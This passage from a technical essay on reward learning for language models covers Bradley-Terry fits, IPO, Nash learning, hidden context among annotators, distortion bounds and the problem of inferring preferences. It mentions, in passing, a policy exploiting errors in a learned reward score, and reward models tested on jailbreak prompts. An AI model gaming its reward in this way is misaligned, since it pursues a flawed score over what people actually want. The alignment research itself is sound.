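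$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0,$$

where $r$ is the true utility and $\hat r$ the learned score. This holds when $\hat r$ is a strictly increasing function of $r$, however much that function stretches some gaps and shrinks others.

The learner sees labels instead of the true order, so Sun and colleagues rely on the assumption described earlier: a true utility exists, and annotators pick the better answer with a probability $\xi$ of at least one half that rises with the gap. They then prove a bound with three small numbers:

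- The reward model agrees with at least $1-\delta\epsilon$ of the annotators' labels.
- On all but a fraction $\kappa$ of pairs, $\xi$ is at least $\sqrt{\epsilon^2+1-3\epsilon}+\epsilon$.
- The model's order then matches the true order on at least $1-4\epsilon-\kappa-\delta$ of pairs.

With $\epsilon=\delta=0.01$, the model must agree with 99.99% of labels and the annotators must be right 99.5% of the time on nearly all pairs. The bound then guarantees the right order on about 95% of pairs, minus $\kappa$. Labels are rarely this clean. If 5% of them are wrong, no model can agree with more than 95% of new labels, and the bound guarantees the right order on at most about 11% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

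A simpler argument supports their conclusion better than the bound does. If annotators are right more than half the time on every pair, a model that sides with the majority on every pair has the true order. This argument depends entirely on the assumption about annotators, which a cycle contradicts. Whatever utilities we give to A, B and C, the answer with the lowest utility beats one of the others 90% of the time. There is then no true order for the model to match. If all pairs are equally common, any ranking of the three agrees with at most 63% of the annotators' choices.

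Order consistency is easier to satisfy than the Bradley-Terry condition. When A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% and A beats C 85%, no Bradley-Terry score matches the rates, but a score can still get the order right. However, if comparisons are sparse, a Bradley-Terry fit can get the order wrong even when a true utility exists. Suppose four answers have true utilities of 0, 1.3, 2.33 and 2.6, and the annotators' noise is standard normal. Annotators compare only the third answer with the first, the fourth with the second, and the second with the first. The answer with the higher utility wins 99%, 90.3% and 90.3% of the time, respectively. A Bradley-Terry score fits these rates perfectly, but with the first answer set at 0, it gives the third 4.60 and the fourth only $2.23+2.23\approx 4.47$. The order is wrong, although the annotators satisfy Sun and colleagues' assumption. Comparing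 the third and fourth answers directly would reveal the error, since annotators prefer the fourth about 61% of the time.

Sun and colleagues propose replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier. The classifier looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison, and its log-odds become the score. With unlimited data and equal numbers of winners and losers, these log-odds are $\log(p_+/p_-)$, the same score that Pukdee and colleagues derive for independent winners and losers. The classifier doesn't solve the problem of missing comparisons. When the comparison of C against A is missing from the cycle, it gives A, B and C scores of 2.20, 0 and −2.20, as the Bradley-Terry fit does.

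Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six base language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true utility and used them to label the answers, with error rates between 5% and 38%. They then used each learned score to pick the best of 500 answers and checked that answer's true utility.

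The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and they lost less performance as label errors increased. The simulated annotators' noise had the logistic form that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so misspecification can't explain the classifiers' advantage, which apparently came from learning better from limited, noisy data. Comparing answers to different prompts also worked better than comparing answers to the same prompt, mainly because two answers to one prompt are often too similar to tell apart.

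These runs are good evidence about picking the best of several answers when a true utility exists. They cannot show whether order is enough for other uses, because the test used only the order.

### Uses that need the gaps

If three answers have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model gives them 0, 1 and 10, their order is the same. Any method that draws several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will therefore pick the same answer with either set of scores.

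Sums over several steps are different, as the earlier example with squared rewards showed. In a two-turn conversation, two answers worth 1 are exactly as good as one worth 0 followed by one worth 2. The learned totals are 2 and 10, so a chatbot trained on them would accept a bad first turn to get a better second one.

Training with a KL penalty goes wrong even in a single turn. The exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ and equal reference probabilities for the three answers, the results are as follows.

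| Scores | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 0.005% | 0.012% | over 99.9% |

Changing $\beta$ cannot fix this, because it scales both gaps by the same factor, so their ratio stays 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. Without the penalty, the policy would always give the best answer, and a correct ranking of the answers would be enough again. But developers include the penalty partly to preserve variety and to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the score.

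One common way of collecting data keeps the order and makes the gaps depend on the procedure. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study datasets in which a language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and a judge picks the best one as the chosen answer. They assume that the judge follows a true reward without error. In the simplest case, the rejected answer is a fresh, independent sample from the same language model. The fitted score then ranks all answers correctly. If no single answer is common, it is approximately

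$$r(x,y)\approx \ln N+(N-1)\ln F(x,y),$$

where $F$ is the share of the language model's answers that $y$ beats. Take an answer better than 90% of the others and one better than 50%. The gap between their scores is 0.59 when $N=2$ and 4.11 when $N=8$, so with $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds between them by 1.8 in one case and by 61 in the other. The true rewards affect the score only through their order. The gaps come from $N$ and from the mix of answers that the language model happens to write.

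In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same $N$ samples as the chosen one, picked either at random or as the worst of them. The better answer then wins every comparison, so an unbounded score can always lower the loss by widening the gaps between scores. The learned score therefore depends on the limits the reward model imposes, but Pukdee and colleagues prove that for a bounded score, the result approaches the independent case as $N$ grows.

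### Learning without a latent score

Some methods avoid the question of a true score by optimising the win rates themselves. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes its goal as beating the answers of some fixed policy $\mu$ as often as possible, minus the usual KL penalty. Writing $p(y\succ y')$ for the probability that an annotator prefers $y$, the best policy is

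$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]\Big).$$

This is the earlier solution with the average win rate against $\mu$ as the reward. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) presents IPO in the same way, with the reference policy as the opponent. IPO therefore still uses a score, but we could in principle measure it by running enough comparisons, without assuming anything about what annotators have in mind.

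A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so unanimous preferences cannot produce unlimited gaps. Suppose every annotator prefers A to B, and $\mu$ gives the two answers equally often. A Bradley-Terry fit keeps widening the gap, and a policy trained on it gives up B completely, whatever the value of $\beta$. For IPO, the win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, counting an answer against itself as half a win. With $\beta=0.1$, the gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^5\approx 148$ and no more. IPO reaches this result with a squared loss,

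$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

which penalises a gap that is too wide as well as one that is too narrow. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted in this way and IPO did not.

When preferences form a cycle, the answer IPO favours can depend on how often each opponent is sampled. If $\mu$ gives answer B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.78, 0.50 and 0.22, so IPO favours A. If $\mu$ gives A 80% of the time instead, C has the 0.78 win rate and IPO favours C. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives a formula for the IPO policy that separates the effect of sampling from that of the reference policy. The formula can also be used to study what happens when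 a deployed policy supplies the answers for its own next round of training.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) removes the fixed opponent. It trains a preference model that takes two answers as input and predicts which one people prefer, so the model can represent a cycle. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. If both choose it, neither can gain by switching. A theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls it a von Neumann winner.

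In the 90% cycle, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. If C beats A only 60% of the time and the other rates stay at 90%, the equilibrium gives A and C 4/9 of the time each and B 1/9. This mixture has an average win rate of one half against each of the three answers. If the preference model has learned the preferences correctly, the mixture depends only on those preferences and not, like the Bradley-Terry ranking, on how often each pair appears in the data.

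Most versions of the game add a KL penalty for each player. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this makes the equilibrium unique. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the regularised game to diffusion models. According to the preference-tuning survey, a version of IPO that compares the policy's own new answers is equivalent to one of the algorithms in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

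Average win rates and equilibria can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. The unpenalised equilibrium always gives A, because A wins more than half the time against each rival. But B's average win rate against the other two answers is 74%, while A's is 51%. A Bradley-Terry fit with equal weights therefore puts B first, as does IPO with an opponent that gives all three answers equally often. No hidden score determines whether A or B is better, so a developer has to decide whether a narrow majority against every rival matters more than a high average.

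A shortage of data is still a problem for Nash learning. A preference model for pairs has to estimate more than a score does, and if the data never compare C with A, they can't show that C wins. Much of the early theory leaves this problem aside. For example, according to the survey of RLHF, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* analyses the case where the preference model is known. An equilibrium also doesn't give each answer a number that a developer could add up over the turns of a conversation.

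### Choice probabilities that fix a utility

In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), the economist Gerard Debreu examined when choice probabilities contain enough information to determine a utility. Ryan (2015) explains in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* that Debreu found simple conditions under which the probability of choosing one option over another is a strictly increasing function of the difference between their utilities. The function does not have to be logistic or known in advance.

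In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) list the conditions. They write $P(a,b)$ for the probability that a person chooses $a$ over $b$, and assume it is never 0 or 1.

- Solvability: if $P(b,a)\ge q\ge P(c,a)$, some option $d$ has $P(d,a)=q$.
- The quadruple condition: if $P(a,b)\ge P(c,d)$, then $P(a,c)\ge P(b,d)$.
- Continuity: $P(x,z)$ depends continuously on $P(x,y)$ and $P(y,z)$.

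The quadruple condition is necessary because $u(a)-u(b)\ge u(c)-u(d)$ rearranges to $u(a)-u(c)\ge u(b)-u(d)$. The 90% cycle violates it. A beats B 90% of the time, which is more than the 50% assigned to comparing C with itself, so the condition requires A to beat C at least as often as B does. But A beats C 10% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time.

When the conditions hold, the choice probabilities determine a cardinal utility, unique except for its zero point and unit. Earlier, the same 99% preference became a gap of 4.60 or 2.33 depending on the assumed noise. A rich enough set of options removes this ambiguity. Suppose we find a series of answers in which each one beats the next 80% of the time. Neighboring answers are then equally far apart in utility, whatever the noise. An answer beats the one two steps away 94.1% of the time if the noise is logistic and 95.4% if it is normal.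 We can therefore use the data to measure how the win rate grows with distance, and so infer the noise that a Bradley-Terry fit has to assume.

Win rates among a small set of options do not determine a unique utility, even after its scale is fixed. Suppose A beats B 85% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 94%. If A has a utility of 1 and C of 0, any utility for B between 0 and 0.5 puts the utility differences in the same order as the win rates. Davidson and Marschak show that for three options, a utility exists exactly when the rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The earlier rates of 80%, 80% and 85% meet this condition, so a utility in Debreu's sense fits data that no Bradley-Terry score can represent.

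There are so many chatbot answers that a suitable ladder may exist, but finding one would require repeated comparisons of the same pairs, which reward-modelling datasets do not contain. Unanimous preferences are another problem. Davidson and Marschak point out that people always choose 6 cents over 5 cents, and also always choose a large sum over nothing. If equal choice probabilities meant equal differences in utility, the extra cent would be worth as much as the large sum. Excluding probabilities of 0 and 1 avoids this contradiction, but near-unanimous choices have a milder form of the same problem, as the examples of the spelling mistake and the wrong president showed.

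*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) distinguishes a utility that is cardinal absolutely from one that is cardinal only relative to a chosen form of representation. Debreu's utility is of the relative kind, because the theorem requires win rates to depend on differences in utility, when they could equally well depend on ratios. Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 compared by differences give the same predictions as values of 1, 2.7 and 7.4 compared by ratios. But the middle option is halfway between the others on the first scale and much closer to the worst on the second. Comparisons between sure options don't determine which scale to use, and the choice can change which action is best if a policy must add values over several turns or average them over uncertain outcomes.

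As Davidson and Marschak describe them, Debreu's conditions concern a single person's choices. In a preference dataset, an answer's 80% win rate may mean that each annotator chooses it 80% of the time, or that 80% of annotators always choose it and the rest never do.

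## Many annotators, one score

A reward model trained on pooled data cannot distinguish noise in each annotator's choices from lasting disagreement between annotators, because its input includes the prompt and the answer but doesn't identify the annotator.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and passing errors of judgment, so ordinary noise is a special case. In one example, the developer of a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the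 grant less. This helps most users slightly but does much more harm to the students who needed the grant.

### What the pooled score measures

Let $u(a,z)$ be the utility of answer $a$ in hidden context $z$, and let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$ when $z$ varies at random. The Borda count from the previous section, an answer's average win rate over the set of answers $\mathcal{A}$, counts a comparison against itself as half a win:

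$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b).$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers exactly by Borda count. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs sampled uniformly, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. A short version of the proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where the slope with respect to each answer's score is zero. This means that for every answer $a$,

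$$\sum_{b}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b}p(a,b)=|\mathcal{A}|\,BC(a).$$

The left side is $G(r(a))$, where $G(t)=\sum_b\sigma(t-r(b))$. Because $G$ is the same for every answer and increases with $t$, an answer with a higher Borda count always has a higher score. If some preferences are unanimous, the fit may have no minimum without a penalty on large scores, but the penalty only adds another increasing term to $G$.

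The same argument works if the developer draws both answers independently from some distribution $\mu$, except that opponents drawn more often count for more. It fails if some pairs are compared more often than independent draws would produce. The fit is then still a projection, as in the previous section, but it need not follow any Borda count.

The Borda count of an answer $a$ is also the average, over people, of the share of answers that each person ranks below $a$, with ties counted as half. It depends only on each person's ranking, so ranking $a$ above another answer adds the same amount to the count whether the person prefers $a$ slightly or vastly.

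### Identical comparisons, opposite averages

Suppose 60% of annotators value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at either 1 or 10. No annotator makes mistakes.

| Minority's utility for B | A's win rate | Fitted gap, A minus B | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.6 | 4 |

The fitted score puts A first in both cases, but B has the higher average utility in the second. Any other deterministic algorithm would also be wrong in one of the cases, because it receives the same data in both and so must put the same answer first. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it is given.

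These averages are meaningful only if we can compare utilities between people. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves the zero and unit of each person's utility arbitrary, so we can't use it to determine whether one person's 10 is more than another's 1. Someone who rejects such comparisons will not think the score got the second case wrong, because they consider the average meaningless.

Noise in the annotators' choices would give the learner some information about how strong their preferences are. If each person followed the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, A would win 55% of comparisons in the first case and 44% in the second, so the fitted score would rank A and B correctly both times. But if the minority valued B at 1.6, A would still win 51% of comparisons even though B had the higher average utility (0.64 against 0.6).

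It also isn't enough for the majority to side with the better average in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers, here called P, Q and R:

| Share of annotators | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average utility** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

P has by far the highest average, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But Q beats R 90% of the time, while P beats R only 60% of the time. This gives Q the highest Borda count, so the fitted score ranks Q first.

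This gives the 60% a reason to lie. If they all claim to prefer R to Q, Q's Borda count falls to 0.40 and R's rises to 0.53, so P wins with 0.57. They have changed the winner by misreporting a comparison that does not involve P. To do this, they need a stake in the result and some idea of how others will answer. Paid annotators may have neither, but customers who rate a product they use every day at least have a stake.

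Under some conditions, the fitted score does rank answers by average utility. Each person's utility for an answer can be written as the average plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the order is right if the deviations are independent across answers and all follow the same distribution, and if any difference in averages, however small, changes the outcome of some comparisons. Normal and uniform deviations both qualify. The result concerns only the order, so the gaps between scores can still be wrong.

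The condition fails when some answers, such as those with information about the Pell Grant, divide people more than others do. In an artificial test, Siththaranjan and colleagues used options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. An option $a$ above 0.8 was worth either $2a$ or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip, so its average was still $a$. The fitted score closely followed the Borda count rather than the average. For example, option 0.9 has the same Borda count as option 0.4.

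### A distribution of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean $m(a)$ and standard deviation $s(a)$, and the predicted win rate is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{m(a)-m(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

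where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people disagree about an answer, a large $s(a)$ lets the model predict win rates closer to even. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, they calculate $r^2$, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers' means. The rest is spread within the answers' own distributions.

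The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF. Annotators picked the more helpful and honest answer in one half of the dataset and the less harmful one in the other. Most harmful requests were in the harmlessness half, so a reward model could score answers to those prompts by harm and answers to the others by helpfulness. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time.

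They then fine-tuned Llama 2 reward models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe and one harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher, and how often its scores matched human helpfulness labels on ordinary prompts.

| Score used | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
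|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, lowest 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the labels produced a reward model that preferred the harmful answer in 47 of the 187 pairs. The distributions did show the conflict, since $r^2$ was lower for the pooled labels than for either set alone. In the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. In the ten-value version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

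In the rows marked "lowest 1%", each answer's score is the value that only 1% of its distribution falls below. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is very helpful by one standard and very bad by the other. A refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1% value is −3.7, against −0.7 for the refusal. With ten values, the ordinary single score led to 47 harmful choices, and this cautious score led to 25.

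The test shows that the method can detect a conflict the researchers already knew about. It is less clear how to interpret $r^2$ for a dataset whose history is unknown, because the two versions gave quite different values for the same labels, and even a single objective left a good deal of spread. The learned distributions also cannot overcome the impossibility result. In the example with A and B, the labels, and therefore the learned distributions, are the same whether the minority values B at 1 or at 10. The cautious rule helped in this test because the disputed answers were the harmful ones, but it could also penalise information about the Pell Grant, which divides people too.

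### How much average utility the pooled score can lose

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) suggested borrowing a measure from voting theory called distortion, the worst loss that can result from not knowing voters' full utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) applied it to RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They divide the best average utility that any allowed policy could achieve by the average utility of the trained policy, and take the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy may achieve only half the best possible average utility.

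They consider one prompt with a finite list of answers, and let the number of comparisons grow without limit. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\lambda(u(x)-u(y)))$. As before, $\lambda$ measures how sharply people respond to differences in utility, and is the same for everyone. The developer draws both answers in each pair independently from a distribution $\mu$. The policy can be any distribution over answers within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. Giving everyone the same utility scale and the same $\lambda$ assumes a way to compare utilities between people, in which someone who answers erratically counts as someone who cares less.

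Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose people choose their worst answer over their best 1% of the time, which makes $\lambda$ about 4.6. Suppose also that 18.7% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81.3% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority picks it 99% of the time, and the majority picks the other answer 61% of the time. The special answer therefore wins half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, so no method can use these data to find it among many. Yet its average utility is 0.187, while that of the others is 0.081. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the win rate only about four times as far from one half, because the logistic curve flattens.

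Making the majority's preference weaker still brings the ratio up to 2.34. In general, if each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}.$$

With several comparisons per person, a method could in principle exploit patterns in each person's preferences. In that case, Gölz and colleagues prove the same limit only for methods, including RLHF and Nash learning, that rarely choose an answer that loses to every other answer.

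Nash learning achieves this bound for any $\mu$, reference policy and KL limit. The proof rests on an inequality between win rates and average utilities $U$:

$$p(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\lambda\Big(\tfrac14\,U(x)-\ell\,U(y)\Big),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\lambda)-\tfrac12}{\lambda}.$$

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any allowed policy, including the one with the best average utility. Substituting the Nash policy for $x$ and the best policy for $y$ makes the left side at least zero, so the best average utility is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash policy's. This is the same bound as above.

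RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, it always gives the answer with the highest Borda count, and its distortion for large $\lambda$ lies between about $\lambda$ and a multiple of $\lambda^2$. With a KL limit, its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\lambda$. Gölz and colleagues treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF because they assume the policy can express any distribution.

Their construction for the exponential case has three answers, X, Y and Z. In a version with $\lambda=4.6$, 96% of people value X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other 4% value only Y, at 1. The average utility is 0.19 for X and 0.04 for Y, and X beats Y 69% of the time. But the developer samples Z for comparison a hundred times as often as X or Y, so nearly all the comparisons involve Z. X beats Z 4.4% of the time, while Y beats Z 4.9% of the time because 4% of people strongly prefer Y. The fitted score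 therefore puts Y above X. Suppose the reference policy gives X and Y about equally often and almost never gives Z. Under the KL limit, training can then shift probability between X and Y but not much towards Z, so the policy moves to Y and gets about a fifth of the average utility that X would have given.

### A mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch, not RLHF itself, causes the exponential loss. If both answers in the example had come from the reference policy, nearly all informative comparisons would have been between X and Y, and the score would have favoured X.

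*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates the fitted scores before training the policy. If $\mu$ equals the reference policy, the distortion is at most a constant times $\lambda$, which is the best possible rate. This bound assumes independent draws from the reference policy, $\lambda\ge 1$ and unlimited comparisons. It matches Nash learning's growth rate but not its exact factor.

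Oko and colleagues find that when the distributions differ, the distortion in a representative range of KL strengths is about $\lambda B$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If an answer is a thousand times as common in the comparisons as in the reference policy's output, $B$ is at least 6.9.

The two papers, which share an author, Haghtalab, do not contradict each other, because Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open. The remaining dispute is over how often real training is close to that case. Training is close to it when a developer draws both answers from the model about to be trained, but may be far from it when a developer reuses a public dataset of other models' answers.

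Gölz and colleagues also prove that if the pairing of answers is correlated instead of independent, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound for any value of $\lambda$. They raise this as a concern about Chatbot Arena, which fits the same formula to votes from people with very different tasks and deliberately gives new and highly ranked models more comparisons.

### One label per pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation of why RLHF works well in practice, judging it by majorities instead of average utility. An answer that a majority prefers to each rival is called a Condorcet winner, and many voting theorists think a good rule should always choose it. In the example with P, Q and R, P is the Condorcet winner, but a Bradley-Terry fit to the full population's preferences ranks Q first.

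Xiao and colleagues observe that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of answers to a prompt, and they allow the labels to form cycles. Every win rate is then 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda count is the number of other answers it beats. An answer that beats all the others has the most wins, so the fit ranks it first. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the fit recovers that ranking.

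However, the "majority" in this theorem is a single person. If a different random annotator labels each of the three pairs in the example, P beats both rivals in 36% of datasets, Q does in another 36%, and R does in 4%. The remaining 24% contain a cycle. The fit therefore follows labels that often misrepresent the population. The theorem also lets each answer's score vary independently, whereas a real reward model shares its parameters across prompts and so still averages over the people who labelled similar prompts.

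Xiao and colleagues call the result largely incidental, a by-product of saving money on labels. They propose that developers who collect several labels per pair train on the majority's choice for each pair. This ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, which is Copeland's voting rule, and always puts a Condorcet winner first. In the example it chooses P. But it treats a majority of 51% like one of 99%, and it would still choose A in the earlier example where a minority values B at 10. It therefore doesn't help the students who need the Pell Grant.

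### Showing the policy who is asking

A chatbot with user accounts can access some of the context that the reward model lacks. Suppose half the users value one answer at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite values. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that conditions on each user's type can reach 1.

Brodkey and colleagues present a method for groups that may overlap, such as older users and coffee experts. It learns a distribution over answers for each group and answers each user from a weighted mix of their groups' distributions. Each person in the training data provides one comparison. Under the same assumptions about utilities and noise, the method achieves Nash learning's bound within every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group. If a group's members share a favourite answer, and the KL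 limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

The researchers tested the new method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one error-free comparison per person. With six overlapping groups, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, 1.08 for the new method, and 1.12 for giving everyone each coffee equally often. Ordinary Nash learning raised average utility in the whole population but lowered it in several groups.

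These losses are far below the worst case, which has no limit when comparisons contain no errors. But the tight KL limit kept every policy fairly close to equal shares. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas, and the figures were 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the new method. The gains depend on groups that predict what people want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the recorded context carries no information about people's utilities, no policy can guarantee more than the original bound allows.

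## An annotator of unknown habits, and the extra data that narrow the utility down

Every positive result so far assumes some rule by which people turn their values into choices, such as adding up rewards or judging regret, with a known kind of noise. Without such a rule, the same choices fit almost any values. Someone may pick answer A because they like it better, because they missed a flaw in it, or because they habitually pick the longer answer.

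### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for behaviour in general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly looks for pairs $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

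Such a pair exists for every reward function, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Suppose a woman in the corridor always walks straight to the door. All of these pairs fit her behaviour:

| Planner | Reward | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | −1 per step | To get out quickly |
| Minimises total reward | +1 per step | To stay, but she always does the opposite of what she wants |
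| Walks to the door whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for a step forward, 0 for a step back | To step forward, for its own sake |

In an earlier section, data from several environments narrowed down the reward, but only because the learner knew how the expert planned. Watching the woman in more corridors doesn't help here, because a planner can specify what she does in each of them, whatever her reward is. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy an AI system follows on her behalf, some reward function makes the policy's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

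Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Take the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a planner that ignores its reward. Together with a reward of zero, this makes a pair that is barely longer than the simplest one. Similarly, putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward gives a pair with the opposite reward and almost the same length. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to think that the woman wants to leave rather than stay, and no amount of further observation adds to it. (The proof requires a programming language in which these operations are short. In a contrived language, any pair could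 be the shortest.)

They also conjecture that the pair most people would find reasonable is much more complex than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because human behaviour is complicated and a complicated pair could still be the shortest way to produce it. The same argument might also count against simplicity in physics, since a law that lists every event would equally "explain" the history of the universe, yet few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason. But two physical theories that predict the same events are equally useful for prediction. An AI system that acts on the reward needs to separate it correctly from the planner, which predicting behaviour doesn't require.

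People often agree about what someone else wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that observation alone cannot supply. These "normative assumptions" can be about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Even a modest one can rule out a lot. For example, if the woman gets what she wants more often than she would by acting at random, the second row of the table is impossible. The Bradley-Terry model is a much stronger assumption of the same kind. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that an assumption of intermediate strength will be enough, such as one that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the person's systematic mistakes.

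Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help too. In one example, Alice has a full house in a poker game and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because his confident play suggests that he has an even better hand. She calls either way, but we could tell which it was from the steps of her reasoning, if we assume that we have correctly identified what each step is about.

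### When attention and default answers are free

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a similar result for comparisons. In Xing's model, the log-odds that an annotator picks A over B are

$$\ln\frac{P(A\succ B)}{1-P(A\succ B)}=\eta+\beta\,\Delta.$$

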